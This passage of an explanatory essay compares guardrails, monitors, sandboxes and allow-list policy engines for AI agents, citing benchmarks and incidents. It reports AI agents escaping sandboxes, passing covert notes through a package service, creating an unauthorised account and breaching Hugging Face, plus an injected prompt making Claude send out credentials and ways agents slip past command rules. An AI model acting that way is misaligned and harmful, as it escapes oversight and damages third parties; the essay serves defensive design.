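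Five models took the text test without extra safety instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the fewest attacks (9.0%) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 with the most (44.2%). Across all five, 840 of 3,000 responses failed. The audit found evidence of harm in 504 of these, while the other 336 only expressed agreement with the attacker. It found such evidence in 251 of the 272 failures on planted-memory attacks, but in only 121 of the 272 failures on information-extraction attacks, where many responses merely explained the agent's policies or configuration.

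The researchers repeated the tests under three further sets of safety instructions, which gave 12,000 pairs of text and sandbox results:

| Text test | Harm in the sandbox | No harm in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Response went along with the attack | 56 | 1,778 |
| Response passed the check | 291 | 9,875 |

Of the 347 cases of sandbox harm, 291 came from tasks on which the model had passed the text test, partly because far more responses passed than failed. Harm followed 3.1% of failed responses and 2.9% of those that passed, so in this experiment the text test barely predicted which tasks would end in harm.

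Tian and colleagues caution against treating the 291 cases as mistakes by the judge. The two tests used separate calls to the model, with different prompts and tool access, and a model may refuse an attack once and comply the next time. The benchmark is also a stress test, so its rates do not estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. It does show a weakness in staged reviews. The audit examined only responses that had failed the text test, so it skipped the responses for 84% of the tasks that ended in sandbox harm.

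### How often guardrails are wrong

Nobody disputes the critics' second premise, that a guardrail can be wrong. It is useful to know how often it is wrong and whether an error rate measured in one setting applies in another.

Human approval is one such fallible check. Claude Code originally read files freely but asked the user before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one the more they saw, which it calls approval fatigue. A user who clicks "yes" every time without reading would therefore behave almost exactly like the average user. The 93% is not an error rate, though, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

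A sandbox that let Claude Code work freely inside its boundary cut approval requests by 84%. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often when it goes off course. Interrupting depends on the user noticing the problem, which gets harder as the agent writes more complicated commands or several agents work at once.

Claude Code's auto mode replaces many permission requests with a classifier that checks proposed actions before they run. It catches about 83% of what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, in which the agent exceeds what the user wanted, so about one overeager action in six gets through. If the misses were independent, an agent that attempted four overeager actions would have a better than even chance of completing at least one.

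Attackers can also try again after a failure. On a benchmark of prompt injection from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts in which the attacker adapted to earlier results. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is

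$$1-(1-0.001)^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

The measured figure may be lower because every attempt failed in some scenarios, while attacks succeeded easily in a few. It may also be due to rounding, because a single-attempt rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1% and give about 5.4% after 100 independent attempts. Either way, a persistent attacker has a much better chance than the single-attempt rate suggests.

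That rate also depends on where the malicious instruction comes from. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Most of the prompt read like routine setup work, but it also included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 tries with that prompt. Its guardrails are meant to catch departures from what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user. The 96% success rate applies only to that prompt, not to such attacks in general. But it is nearly a thousand times the rate on the benchmark, so a developer who quotes only the benchmark leaves out a way for attackers to get in.

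The effect of an instruction in the prompt can also fade within a few steps. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run after inserting a message that limited the scope to the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next step, and 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between.

Safety instructions also had a smaller effect on actions than on text in *SafeClawBench*. A layered set of instructions cut the share of failed text responses by about two thirds, from 28.0% to 9.1%. In the sandbox, the same instructions reduced cases of harm by about 39%, from 124 to 76 out of 3,000, so a developer who measured only the text would overestimate the benefit.

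This supports the second premise and makes it more specific. A guardrail's error rate, like a clean test record, holds only for inputs similar to those it was measured on, and an attacker can choose different ones.

### The defence of logs and monitors

A program that monitors a run can stop an action before it takes effect, which a log that people read afterwards cannot do. In August, Anthropic described a new classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

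The reply is correct, but a monitor that blocks actions does more than log them. It is either a guardrail, to which the second premise applies, or a policy engine, which is what the critics want. Anthropic accepts either type of monitor from outside organisations that run hacking tests on its unreleased models. It asks them to give the monitor the limits of the exercise and to end any run that exceeds those limits.

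The guardrails on released products were switched off during the hacking incidents, so the incidents do not show that those guardrails would have failed. Anthropic tested several of them on the first three incidents. The new blocking monitor caught the behaviour reliably, the classifiers that protect the released model Claude Fable 5 against misuse for hacking would have blocked all three attacks, and auto mode would have stopped two. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic built the blocking monitor in response to these incidents, so the incidents are a weak test of how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

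Sensitive monitors also raise false alarms. Anthropic does not use its hacking classifiers or auto mode in cybersecurity evaluations because they would flag too much legitimate work. When real incidents are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor flags only a small share of harmless runs. A monitor that wrongly stopped 1% of the 141,006 runs would interrupt about 1,400 harmless ones to catch six. People who deal with many false alarms may also start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments, which then stayed in use too long.

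Logs are useful even when they do not stop an attack. Investigators can use the transcripts to reconstruct each attack step by step and to rerun the models from chosen points under altered conditions. Outsiders can also use them to check Anthropic's account. METR's agreement gives it access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. Without a record, the affected organisations might never have learned of the intrusions, and if they had, they would have had to take Anthropic's word for what happened.

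Developers can also use this evidence to fix their rules. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to check before each evaluation that the sandbox has no unintended connection and that the exercise can be solved, since a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. Prompts must also state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction stays clear even if a connection is open by mistake and the stated fact is false.

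A fixed action list also needs this kind of repair. Users soon complain when a list wrongly omits an action, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued, but they have no reason to complain when it wrongly includes one. The developer can often find that second mistake only in a log. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic restricted some types of internet access during testing only after it uncovered the forms and other unintended actions.

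## What a sandbox guarantees

A sandbox blocks an agent's access to files, networks and processes outside its boundary, whatever the agent is trying to do. It doesn't depend on detecting harm, as a guardrail does, or on someone reading a log in time. A developer can therefore state what the sandbox guarantees and list the assumptions behind that guarantee. Critics can accept this, since one premise of their argument is that a sandbox limits what an agent can reach but not how the agent uses it.

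### How the boundary works

To open a file or a network connection, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which carries out the request or refuses it. Developers can limit which of an agent's requests the kernel carries out, or put further barriers around the agent.

A process sandbox runs the agent's commands on the user's own machine with reduced permissions. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, every program that a command starts inherits the same limits, so the agent cannot escape them by launching a second program (Wiesen, *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*). A container gives code its own view of files and processes but normally shares the host machine's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor isolates it from the host. Egress controls restrict outgoing network traffic, usually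 with a firewall or a proxy (a relay for connections) that allows only listed destinations.

| Mechanism | Property it enforces | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Commands, and any programs they start, use only the permitted files and connections | The kernel has no flaw the agent can exploit, and no program outside the sandbox runs unrestricted commands for the agent |
| Container | Code uses only the files and processes inside the container | The shared kernel, or the layer shielding it, has no exploitable flaw, and nobody has placed sensitive host files inside |
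| Virtual machine | Code cannot touch the host except through the folders and channels they share | The hypervisor and the hardware work correctly, and they share only what the developer intended |
| Egress control | Code connects only to listed destinations | All traffic passes through the control, the agent cannot change its rules, and no listed destination relays traffic elsewhere |

Wiesen describes what it took to enforce the sandbox on Windows. Windows had no ready-made equivalent of the tools that Codex uses on macOS and Linux, so the team created an identity that belongs to no person. Before a command can change a file, Windows checks that both the user and this identity have permission. The team gave the identity permission to write in the project folder but not in the user's other folders. A command can therefore edit the project's code but not the user's tax records, although the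 user can edit both.

The team's first attempt to block the network changed the settings that networked programs normally read, so that the programs tried to connect to a dead address. This stopped much of the traffic from common developer tools, but it guaranteed nothing, because a program could ignore the settings and open a connection itself. Wiesen calls this block "advisory". The current version needs an administrator's permission at setup. It runs commands under separate Windows accounts, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them, including traffic from programs that ignore the settings.

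### How Anthropic and OpenAI choose a boundary

Anthropic uses a different design for each of its three main agent products. Code that Claude writes in claude.ai, the company's chat service, runs on Anthropic's servers in a container whose files last for one session. The container uses gVisor, software that stands between the code and the server's kernel. The code cannot damage the user's computer, but it cannot work on the files there either.

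Claude Code needs files on the user's machine, so it runs commands there in a process sandbox. The sandbox's guarantee covers only commands that run inside it. A privileged process outside the sandbox determines for each command whether to apply the limits. Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected prompt, or a tired user's careless approval, can cause that process to run a command without those limits.

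Anthropic doesn't expect the office workers who use Claude Cowork to judge shell commands, so Cowork relies on a virtual machine that can access only the folder the user selects and Claude's own settings folder. Two of the machine's six isolation mechanisms sit outside its kernel, so they would still hold if Claude took full control of everything inside. At first the whole agent ran in the virtual machine, and no component could grant an exception. But Cowork became unusable if the machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside and left only code execution inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still restricts that code.

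Anthropic also moved the local servers that connect Claude to other tools out of the virtual machine, partly because they were harder to audit inside it. They now run on the host like any other software the user installs, so the virtual machine does not confine them.

OpenAI rejected a virtual machine for Codex on Windows because Codex has to work with the developer's actual files and tools, and because the home edition of Windows does not include Microsoft's disposable virtual machine. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the default limits for a software project. Commands have no network access. They can change files in the project folder, but not Codex's settings or the scripts that Git, a version-control program, runs automatically. They can read most files that the user can read, because compilers and other tools depend on files all over the machine.

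Because the agent can read files broadly, it may be able to read those containing passwords or access keys, so the network block has to keep those secrets from leaving. That protection weakens as soon as a user opens the network to download a library. To reduce this risk, OpenAI lets users make chosen files unreadable. Users can also write rules that let commands with certain beginnings run outside the sandbox, without its limits.

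### The case for relying on a sandbox

A sandbox's limits apply regardless of what the model intends or who gave the instruction. In Anthropic's February exercise, a pasted prompt got Claude to send out an employee's cloud credentials. Anthropic concludes that only controls in the environment could have reliably defended against that prompt. An egress control would have blocked the outgoing request, and a file boundary would have kept Claude from accessing the credentials.

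The guarantee is simplest for a credential that never enters the sandbox. No prompt, however clever, can make an agent reveal a password that it cannot read. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use whatever files, credentials and network access its environment provides, which is a good reason to provide few of them. Several products follow this principle:

- Claude Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the host's password store and gives the virtual machine a token for the session with narrower permissions.
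- The cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while it installs software, then removes them before the agent starts work, according to OpenAI's documentation.
- OpenAI's toolkit for building agents separates the harness from the place where the model's code runs, so that credentials stay out of the latter, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026).

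Keeping a key outside the sandbox prevents the agent from stealing it, but not necessarily from getting it used. If the shop keeps its payment key in the refund tool, outside the sandbox, the agent cannot take the key and use it next week from another computer. But it can still request a refund, and the tool will use the key to pay the refund if the rules allow.

Sandboxes also suit work whose steps nobody can list in advance. Wiesen's team rejected one strong form of isolation built into Windows because it was designed for apps whose needs are known before they run. Codex uses shells, package managers, build tools and whatever other programs it selects. A developer can confine all of these to one folder without predicting each command. It would be difficult to support the same work with a fixed action list unless the list included the shell.

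The boundary also doesn't depend on a particular model. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents tools that run every command from Claude Code, Codex or another agent called Pi in a Linux sandbox with access only to chosen folders and hosts. Willison and his colleagues wanted safer ways to run coding agents, including with smaller, less capable models. A weaker model may be easier to fool, but its commands can still reach only those folders and hosts.

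### When the sandbox is missing

These guarantees hold only if the sandbox is running. GitLab, a software development platform, runs some of its agents' tasks in a sandbox based on software that Anthropic released. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, if that software is missing or lacks the privileges it needs, the task runs without the sandbox's file and network limits, including any network rules that an administrator has set, and a warning appears in the job's log. The task can then reach any destination that the machine running it can reach.

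The sandbox therefore fails open, like the gates in *Reason Less, Verify More*. GitLab chose this so that work could continue. But because a task can finish normally without a sandbox, a successful result is no evidence that one was in place.

Administrators can require the sandbox, so that a job fails if the sandbox cannot start. However, the check looks for a command by name, and a project that supplies its own software image or setup script controls which program has that name. GitLab therefore does not claim that the requirement guarantees isolation for such projects. It recommends also restricting traffic where the jobs run, for instance with a firewall on the host.

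A setup script can also undermine the rule about keeping credentials out. GitLab's *Security considerations* warns that the script runs outside the sandbox, with the access tokens of the user who started the task. Anyone who can edit the project's configuration file can influence what runs under that user's identity. The sandbox may confine everything the agent does later, but it doesn't prevent the setup script from exposing secrets before the agent starts.

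A running sandbox can still have the wrong boundary. GitLab offers an optional list of more than 100 approved domains for development tools, including GitHub and Amazon's storage service, and warns that data could leave through them. Similarly, a permitted folder may contain a link to a file elsewhere on the machine, so Anthropic advises developers to resolve such links before checking whether a path is allowed. Such mistakes can be serious, as when Anthropic's misconfigured hacking evaluations left models connected to the internet.

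### The July 2026 breach

Agents can also break through a boundary that is in place. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and OpenAI's agents did so on a much larger scale before they attacked Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in released products. The agents worked in containers without direct internet access, but they could install software through a package service on OpenAI's internal network, and that service could reach the internet.

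Many of the agents faced tasks that may have been impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and tasks from this unsolved group made up 93% of those that agents discussed with one another. They communicated by leaving notes in the package service. Agents had begun doing this in May, during training, using the credentials OpenAI had given them for downloading packages. They did so without exploiting a flaw, and the boundary was intact at that point, but they were using permitted access in a way nobody had planned.

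OpenAI had chances to stop what followed. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, responders found an unauthorised administrator account on it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents again reached the internet through the service, this time because of a previously unknown flaw.

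One agent got past some parts of the sandbox's boundary but not others. It took full control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. It then got out through the package service. Between 11 and 13 July, agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to it.

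GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) describes agents getting out through the only service on the sandbox's allow-list, a package service. OpenAI calls this the principal route and notes that some of its research environments also had controlled web access. Either way, an assumption behind the guarantee was false. The sandbox could keep the agents off the internet only if the package service did not connect them to it. The service's code was therefore part of the trusted computing base, which is all the code and configuration that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Each additional service a sandbox permits may enlarge that base.

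OpenAI has since removed the package service from these environments. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one layer of network controls at the sandbox and an independent layer in the surrounding infrastructure. The second layer helps if the first breaks, but adds little if both permit the same vulnerable service. OpenAI is therefore also isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining services.

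Independent researchers have examined only part of this history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, which focuses on how the agents used their message board to carry out the attack. OpenAI requested the analysis and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. The account here of the warnings in May and June is therefore OpenAI's own, although OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike, among others, to validate its key findings.

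A sandbox for a deliberately hostile model would need more than an ordinary hypervisor. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) point out in *Guillotine* that such a hypervisor shares parts of the processor, such as memory caches, with the code it confines, and that information about the hypervisor can leak through these shared parts. They propose separate processor cores and memory for the model and the hypervisor, a formal proof that the hypervisor's code is correct, and a restart in offline mode if one of the hypervisor's internal checks fails.

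The hypervisor design still needs a separate detector to decide when the model is misbehaving. It treats this detector as part of the trusted computing base but doesn't specify how it works. If the detector misses an attack, the model may keep its normal access even if the hypervisor is perfectly verified.

### What isolation hides

Isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. Customers' security software could not inspect activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, which looks like a single opaque process from outside. A company that has to monitor all its computers may therefore find a stronger sandbox harder to approve.

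The developer who builds the boundary can avoid this conflict by also recording what happens inside it. Guillotine's hypervisor could pause the model and inspect its memory, and OpenAI keeps telemetry from Codex itself in addition to setting technical limits on it. But customers then depend on the developer's records instead of their own tools.

OpenAI's experience shows why a sandbox needs this kind of monitoring. After the agents breached Hugging Face, the company estimated that its current monitor, which examines the agents' written reasoning and actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Somebody also has to act on the alert, as the June alarm showed.

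### Harm inside the boundary

A sandbox can work as designed and still fail to prevent harm. OpenAI gives an example with Codex, which can normally change any ordinary file in the project folder. Many projects store a code-formatting tool there, and the user's editor may run it each time the user saves a file. If an agent inserted malicious code into the tool, the next save would run that code outside the sandbox, with the user's permissions instead of the agent's. Git often ignores the folder that holds such tools, so the user might not see the change when reviewing the agent's work.

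The sandbox's guarantee holds throughout, because the agent only wrote to a file it was allowed to change. Codex protects its own settings and Git's automatic scripts against this kind of delayed effect, but these exceptions are a short deny-list inside the permitted folder and cover only the places OpenAI thought of. OpenAI accepts that the sandbox cannot solve the whole problem and relies on training the model to use its access as the user intends, so protection against harm inside the boundary again depends partly on the model's behaviour.

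Network permissions leave a similar gap. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, and an outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make it upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic's fix checks that each request carries the token issued to that virtual machine, so it covers what the agent is doing as well as where it is connecting.

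The third premise is therefore right about the main limitation but slightly too sweeping, because a sandbox can restrict some uses of a resource as well as access to it. Cowork, for example, can make a folder read-only, or let Claude write to files without deleting them. But these rules cover broad operations and do not determine whether a particular change is good. An agent that can write to a file but not delete it can still replace the contents with nonsense.

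For the shop, a sound sandbox can guarantee that the refund agent never reads the payment key, never changes a file outside its folder and never connects directly to anything except the refund gateway. It cannot determine whether the customer asking for $480 is owed the money.

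## How a fixed list of actions is enforced

Critics want a fixed list of actions to limit the refunds themselves, which a sandbox cannot do. Their fourth premise is that the list limits what an agent can do, whatever the model outputs. This is true only if the software enforcing the list meets certain conditions and each entry is narrow enough to exclude some actions.

### Why the list names what is allowed

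In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, Schneier imagines a user who asks an agent to book a flight. The airline's website shows the flight as sold out, so the agent hacks the airline. Another agent, asked to save its user money on a phone plan, cancels the plan or gets someone else to pay for it. When he wrote this in June 2026, Schneier knew of no AI that had done such things. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

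Suppose the flight agent has an allow-list with two entries, one for searching flights and one for booking a seat that is on sale. The list stops the agent from hacking the airline, even if nobody thought of hacking, because breaking into a computer is not on it. A deny-list would stop the agent only if the list's author had thought of hacking. The author of an allow-list therefore has to judge only the listed actions, instead of imagining every harmful action in advance.

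Someone still has to judge well which actions belong on the list. If the phone agent's list includes cancelling a plan, the agent is allowed to cancel one. Schneier does not propose allow-lists, and he writes that there is no way to stop AI models from causing incidental harm while doing harmless tasks. His argument supports refusing actions that nobody foresaw, but it does not show that an allow-list can prevent bad uses of approved actions.

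### Three conditions from 1972

The classic conditions for enforcing such a list come from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its main worry was a user with legitimate access who might write programs to take control of the machine. Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. An AI agent is in the position of that user's program. The monitor must meet three conditions:

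1. It checks every action, without exception.
2. Nothing that it governs can alter it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The monitor must be small enough for people to establish that it works correctly in every case and that no program bypasses it. Attack tests cannot establish this. Anderson reports that every known team of testers had broken into the systems of the time, and that even a failed attack would have left a system's security unknown.

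If a system exempts a program from the checks, that program becomes part of the security mechanism (the trusted computing base), so it too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. Anderson gives the example of GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended most of these checks while the operating system worked on the program's behalf. The trusted computing base therefore included the operating system and its supporting software, which had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

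For the shop's $500 limit, the trusted computing base includes the policy engine and its rules, the gateway that consults the engine, and the network controls that stop the agent from reaching the payment system another way. It also includes the refund tool, which must pay the amount in the call and nothing else. The model, its prompt and its memory are outside the base.

The check on who is calling also belongs in the base. Brooker's sample rule admits only the refund agent, so trusted software has to establish which program is calling. In a tutorial on a refund tool, Amazon Web Services (AWS) switches off the gateway's check on callers to keep the exercise simple, but tells developers to use one in production. Anderson's reference monitor also depends on other measures to identify users and protect the hardware.

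The monitor must also check exactly what will run. Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, describes an attack on an ordinary permission prompt. The user approves the agent's request to write to a folder, and a helper agent replaces that folder with a link to the user's home directory before the permission takes effect. This gap usually lasts a few hundred microseconds, but an attacker can keep trying. Zed's software detects the swap and refuses to run the command. A policy engine needs the same protection, because a program that could change a refund's amount after the check could bypass the $500 limit.

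### Menus and named tools

A list with vague entries permits a great deal, even if it is perfectly enforced. The strictest kind of list is a menu of complete actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this the action-selector pattern. In the paper's example, a customer service chatbot can fetch a link to the customer's last order, or direct the customer to the settings page for passwords or for payment details. The model turns the customer's message into one of these choices. The results never go back to the model, so instructions that an attacker has hidden in an order record cannot influence its next choice.

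Someone who fully controlled the model could at worst make it choose the wrong action from a list that a person can read in full. A shop's list could include "refund this order in full", with ordinary software supplying the order number and price so that the model can't choose the amount. A customer can still write a manipulative message, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest deleting the message from the model's context before the model writes its reply. They use a fixed list in only two of their ten case studies because most of the agents need more freedom.

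A looser list names the tools and lets the model fill in the arguments. If the list includes a tool for sending money and leaves the recipient and amount open, the agent can send any sum to anyone. A developer can also fix some arguments and leave others open. In another of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' patterns, an assistant has to email the day's schedule to its user's boss. Before it reads anything untrusted, it commits to reading the calendar and emailing the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add an action or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

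A list that restricts tools but not their arguments misses some attacks. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) sorted the 629 cases in AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs a user's task with an attack hidden in material the agent reads. In 524 cases, the attack requires a tool that the task does not. In 85, it uses only tools the task also needs but changes an argument such as the recipient. The remaining 20 fit neither group. Even a list of exactly the tools each task needs would block none of those 85 attacks, about 14% of the total. In the banking tasks, the share is 42 of 144, or 29%.

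### A refund under a Cedar policy

Rules on arguments can close this gap. AWS sells a policy engine for agents, which it released for general use in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Developers write its rules in Cedar, an open-source language for authorisation. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* divides each rule into an effect (permit or forbid), a scope (the caller, tool and gateway it covers) and any further conditions. For a request $r$ at the refund gateway, Brooker's rule amounts to

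$$\text{allow}(r) \iff \text{caller}(r) = \text{refund agent} \;\wedge\; \text{tool}(r) = \text{refund} \;\wedge\; \text{amount}(r) < 500$$

provided that no other rule permits or forbids a refund. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it. The order of the rules makes no difference. The language has no loops and stores no information between requests, which makes its rules much easier to analyse than an ordinary program.

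A $480 request from the refund agent satisfies all three conditions, so the engine allows it. In a test of a similar rule, AWS requests $750 and gives "Defective product" as the reason. The engine should refuse this request because of the amount, regardless of the reason given. It would also refuse a request for exactly $500, because the rule allows only smaller amounts.

Under this rule, whatever the model outputs, the gateway forwards a refund call only if the call comes from the refund agent and its amount is below 500. This guarantee assumes that the gateway and engine work correctly and that no other rule permits refunds. To conclude that no single refund reaches $500, the shop must also know that every call goes through the gateway and that the refund tool pays the stated amount in dollars.

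A rule that permits refunds below $500 checks only the amount of each refund. It therefore permits a refund of minus $200, and what happens next depends on the refund tool. The rule does not check whether the customer is owed anything or limit how many $480 refunds the agent can make.

The strength of a rule also depends on who supplies the data it checks. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* distinguishes details in the caller's identity token, which the model cannot alter, from the tool's arguments, which the model writes. But one of its sample rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date and takes that date from the arguments. A model that supplies a false date could get past the rule unless other software checks the date against the order record.

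The tool pays the same amount that the engine checked, so the model can't get around the limit by giving a false amount. A limit on an argument is firm if the argument determines the effect, as an amount does. If the argument only describes a fact, such as a date, trusted software has to supply or confirm it.

A Cedar rule can contain a guardrail. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes rules that get a score between 0 and 1 from Amazon's guardrail service and compare it with a threshold. Although the comparison is exact, such a rule can be wrong in the same way as any other guardrail because the score is an estimate.

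AWS's gateway also hides any tool that the rules would always refuse, which AWS argues prevents a model from trying to call it. The guarantee does not depend on this hiding, because the engine would still refuse the call if a model guessed the tool's name or found it in a document.

### Why a shell removes the limit

If a fixed list includes a command shell, the agent can supply any program as the shell's argument. The list is still finite and the agent cannot change it, but the list no longer rules out anything a program could do, so only the sandbox limits the agent.

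Developers sometimes try to restore the limit with rules about the command's text. Zed lets users forbid commands that match a pattern, such as any command starting with `git`. An agent can get round that rule by passing the command to a second shell, storing it in a variable, saving it in a script with another name, or using Python. Zed considers such rules useful for guiding a well-behaved agent but no obstacle to even a slightly sophisticated attacker, so it also uses the operating system to restrict what the shell can do.

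An allow-list of commands can fail too. Suppose it contains only `cargo run`, which builds and runs a project written in the programming language Rust. The command runs whatever code the project contains, including a file named `build.rs` that runs before the rest is compiled. An agent that can edit the project can put any program in that file. The command's text stays the same whatever the file contains, so checking the text alone cannot limit what the command does. Checking the files as well would require the engine to predict what an arbitrary program will do, which Rice's theorem rules out in general.

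If an agent has a shell, the developer can restore a firm limit by approving only exact commands that run only programs the agent cannot change. The agent then has a fixed list of complete actions again, without the flexibility the shell was meant to provide.

Anderson's panel also thought that people with different clearances could safely share a database on existing machines if they could only submit queries and if trustworthy staff built and maintained the system. Once users could write programs, the panel found no commercial system that anyone could certify as secure.

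The fourth premise is therefore misleading for coding agents such as Codex, which rely on a shell. Similarly, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents with powerful tools are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models.

### Rules for each task

A shop can write the rule for one refund tool by hand. But a general assistant may have dozens of tools, and whether a payment is legitimate or theft may depend on the user's request. Two research systems, ToolFence and ActGov, use language models to help write rules that make such distinctions.

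Before the agent reads anything beyond the user's request, ToolFence gives that request and trusted descriptions of the tools to a separate language model, which works out which permissions the task needs. Each permission covers one tool and sets where any sensitive argument must come from, when in the task the agent may use the tool, and how many times.

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. The permission covers one payment of exactly $100 to an account that appears in that bill. A monitor that contains no language model compares each proposed call with the permissions. If a malicious message leads the agent to propose the same payment to an account that isn't in the bill, the monitor blocks it.

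ToolFence's monitor is a Petri net, a model of a process in which each step uses up tokens. Each token stands for permission to make a call. The monitor checks the call and reserves the token in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous calls cannot both use the last token. Text from a tool can supply a value that a permission requires, but it cannot create a token. However, the set of allowed actions is not fixed, because another language model may grant a new permission during the task if the agent proposes a call that no existing permission covers.

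*ActGov* prepares its rules before the agent goes into use. In the main experiments, GPT-5.5 drafted them from descriptions of the tools, records of normal tasks and records of attacks. Z3, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, then searched for gaps:

$$\exists\, r, v : \;\; \text{Domain}(r) \,\wedge\, P(r, v) \,\wedge\, \neg A(r, v)$$

Here $r$ is a possible set of facts about a call, $v$ is the decision to allow or refuse it, $P$ is the set of rules and $A$ is a safety requirement. The formula is true if the rules can produce a decision that breaks the requirement. Whenever Z3 finds such a case, the model has to revise the rules. The researchers ran ten rounds of revision with human review, then froze the rules.

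Both teams tested their systems against prompt injection. In the table, ToolFence protects an agent that runs on the model Qwen3-max, and ActGov protects one that runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Task completion is the share of tasks the agent finishes when nobody attacks it.

| System | Benchmark | Attack success, without and with the system | Task completion, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
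| ToolFence | AgentDojo | 21.2%, 0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
| ToolFence | ASB (hidden instructions and false memories) | 40.2%, 4.2% | 71.5%, 67.2% |
| ToolFence | MCPTox (malicious tool descriptions) | 38.1%, 6.1% | 67.2%, 65.4% |
| ToolFence | AgentLAB (attacks spread over many steps) | 76.3%, 29.4% | 62.4%, 61.1% |
| ActGov | AgentDojo | 6.1%, 0% | 87.8%, 75.5% |
| ActGov | AgentDyn (tasks that involve legitimate instructions from outsiders) | 8.6%, 0.7% | 76.7%, 60.0% |

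These results cannot be used to rank the two systems, because the models and attacks differed. Zero successful attacks also does not prove that attacks are impossible. ActGov's AgentDojo result comes from about 315 cases that were not used to write the rules. Even if these cases were independent, seeing no successful attacks among them would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1%. Without ActGov, only about 19 of the attacks succeeded.

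ToolFence's experiments support using rules on arguments. On ASB, with Llama 3.3 as the agent's model, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against the full system and 24.0% without the checks on arguments. The researchers also tested a version that could not grant new permissions during a task, which is closer to a fixed action list. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against it, about the same as against the full system, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

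The AgentLAB result shows how attacks can succeed even when permissions are enforced exactly. The attacks scatter instructions across several records so that a malicious step can look necessary to the task. Li and colleagues report that the reviewing model may then grant overly broad permissions, which the monitor enforces as written. The attack texts had been refined against a different model and then left unchanged, so an attacker who tailored them to ToolFence might succeed more often.

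In a separate experiment, ToolFence's strictest settings allowed five of 285 unauthorised calls, all from one task. In that task, the user's request gave the attacker's account number as the new landlord's. The monitor could confirm that the number came from the user, but not that it belonged to the landlord.

### Who writes the rules

A policy engine enforces a rule the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it, so it still guarantees that every permitted call conforms to the rules. However, who wrote the rules affects whether they permit only what the developer intended.

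Logical analysis can answer part of that question. In AWS's product, an administrator can describe a rule in ordinary language, and a language model translates it into Cedar. Software then checks that the rule refers to real tools and arguments, and looks for logical errors. One of AWS's example rules can never permit anything because it requires a customer to be in both the gold and the platinum tier. Another example adds a condition to an exception in a discount rule, which looks stricter but allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old rule would have blocked. The analysis is also useful for rules written by people, who make such mistakes too.

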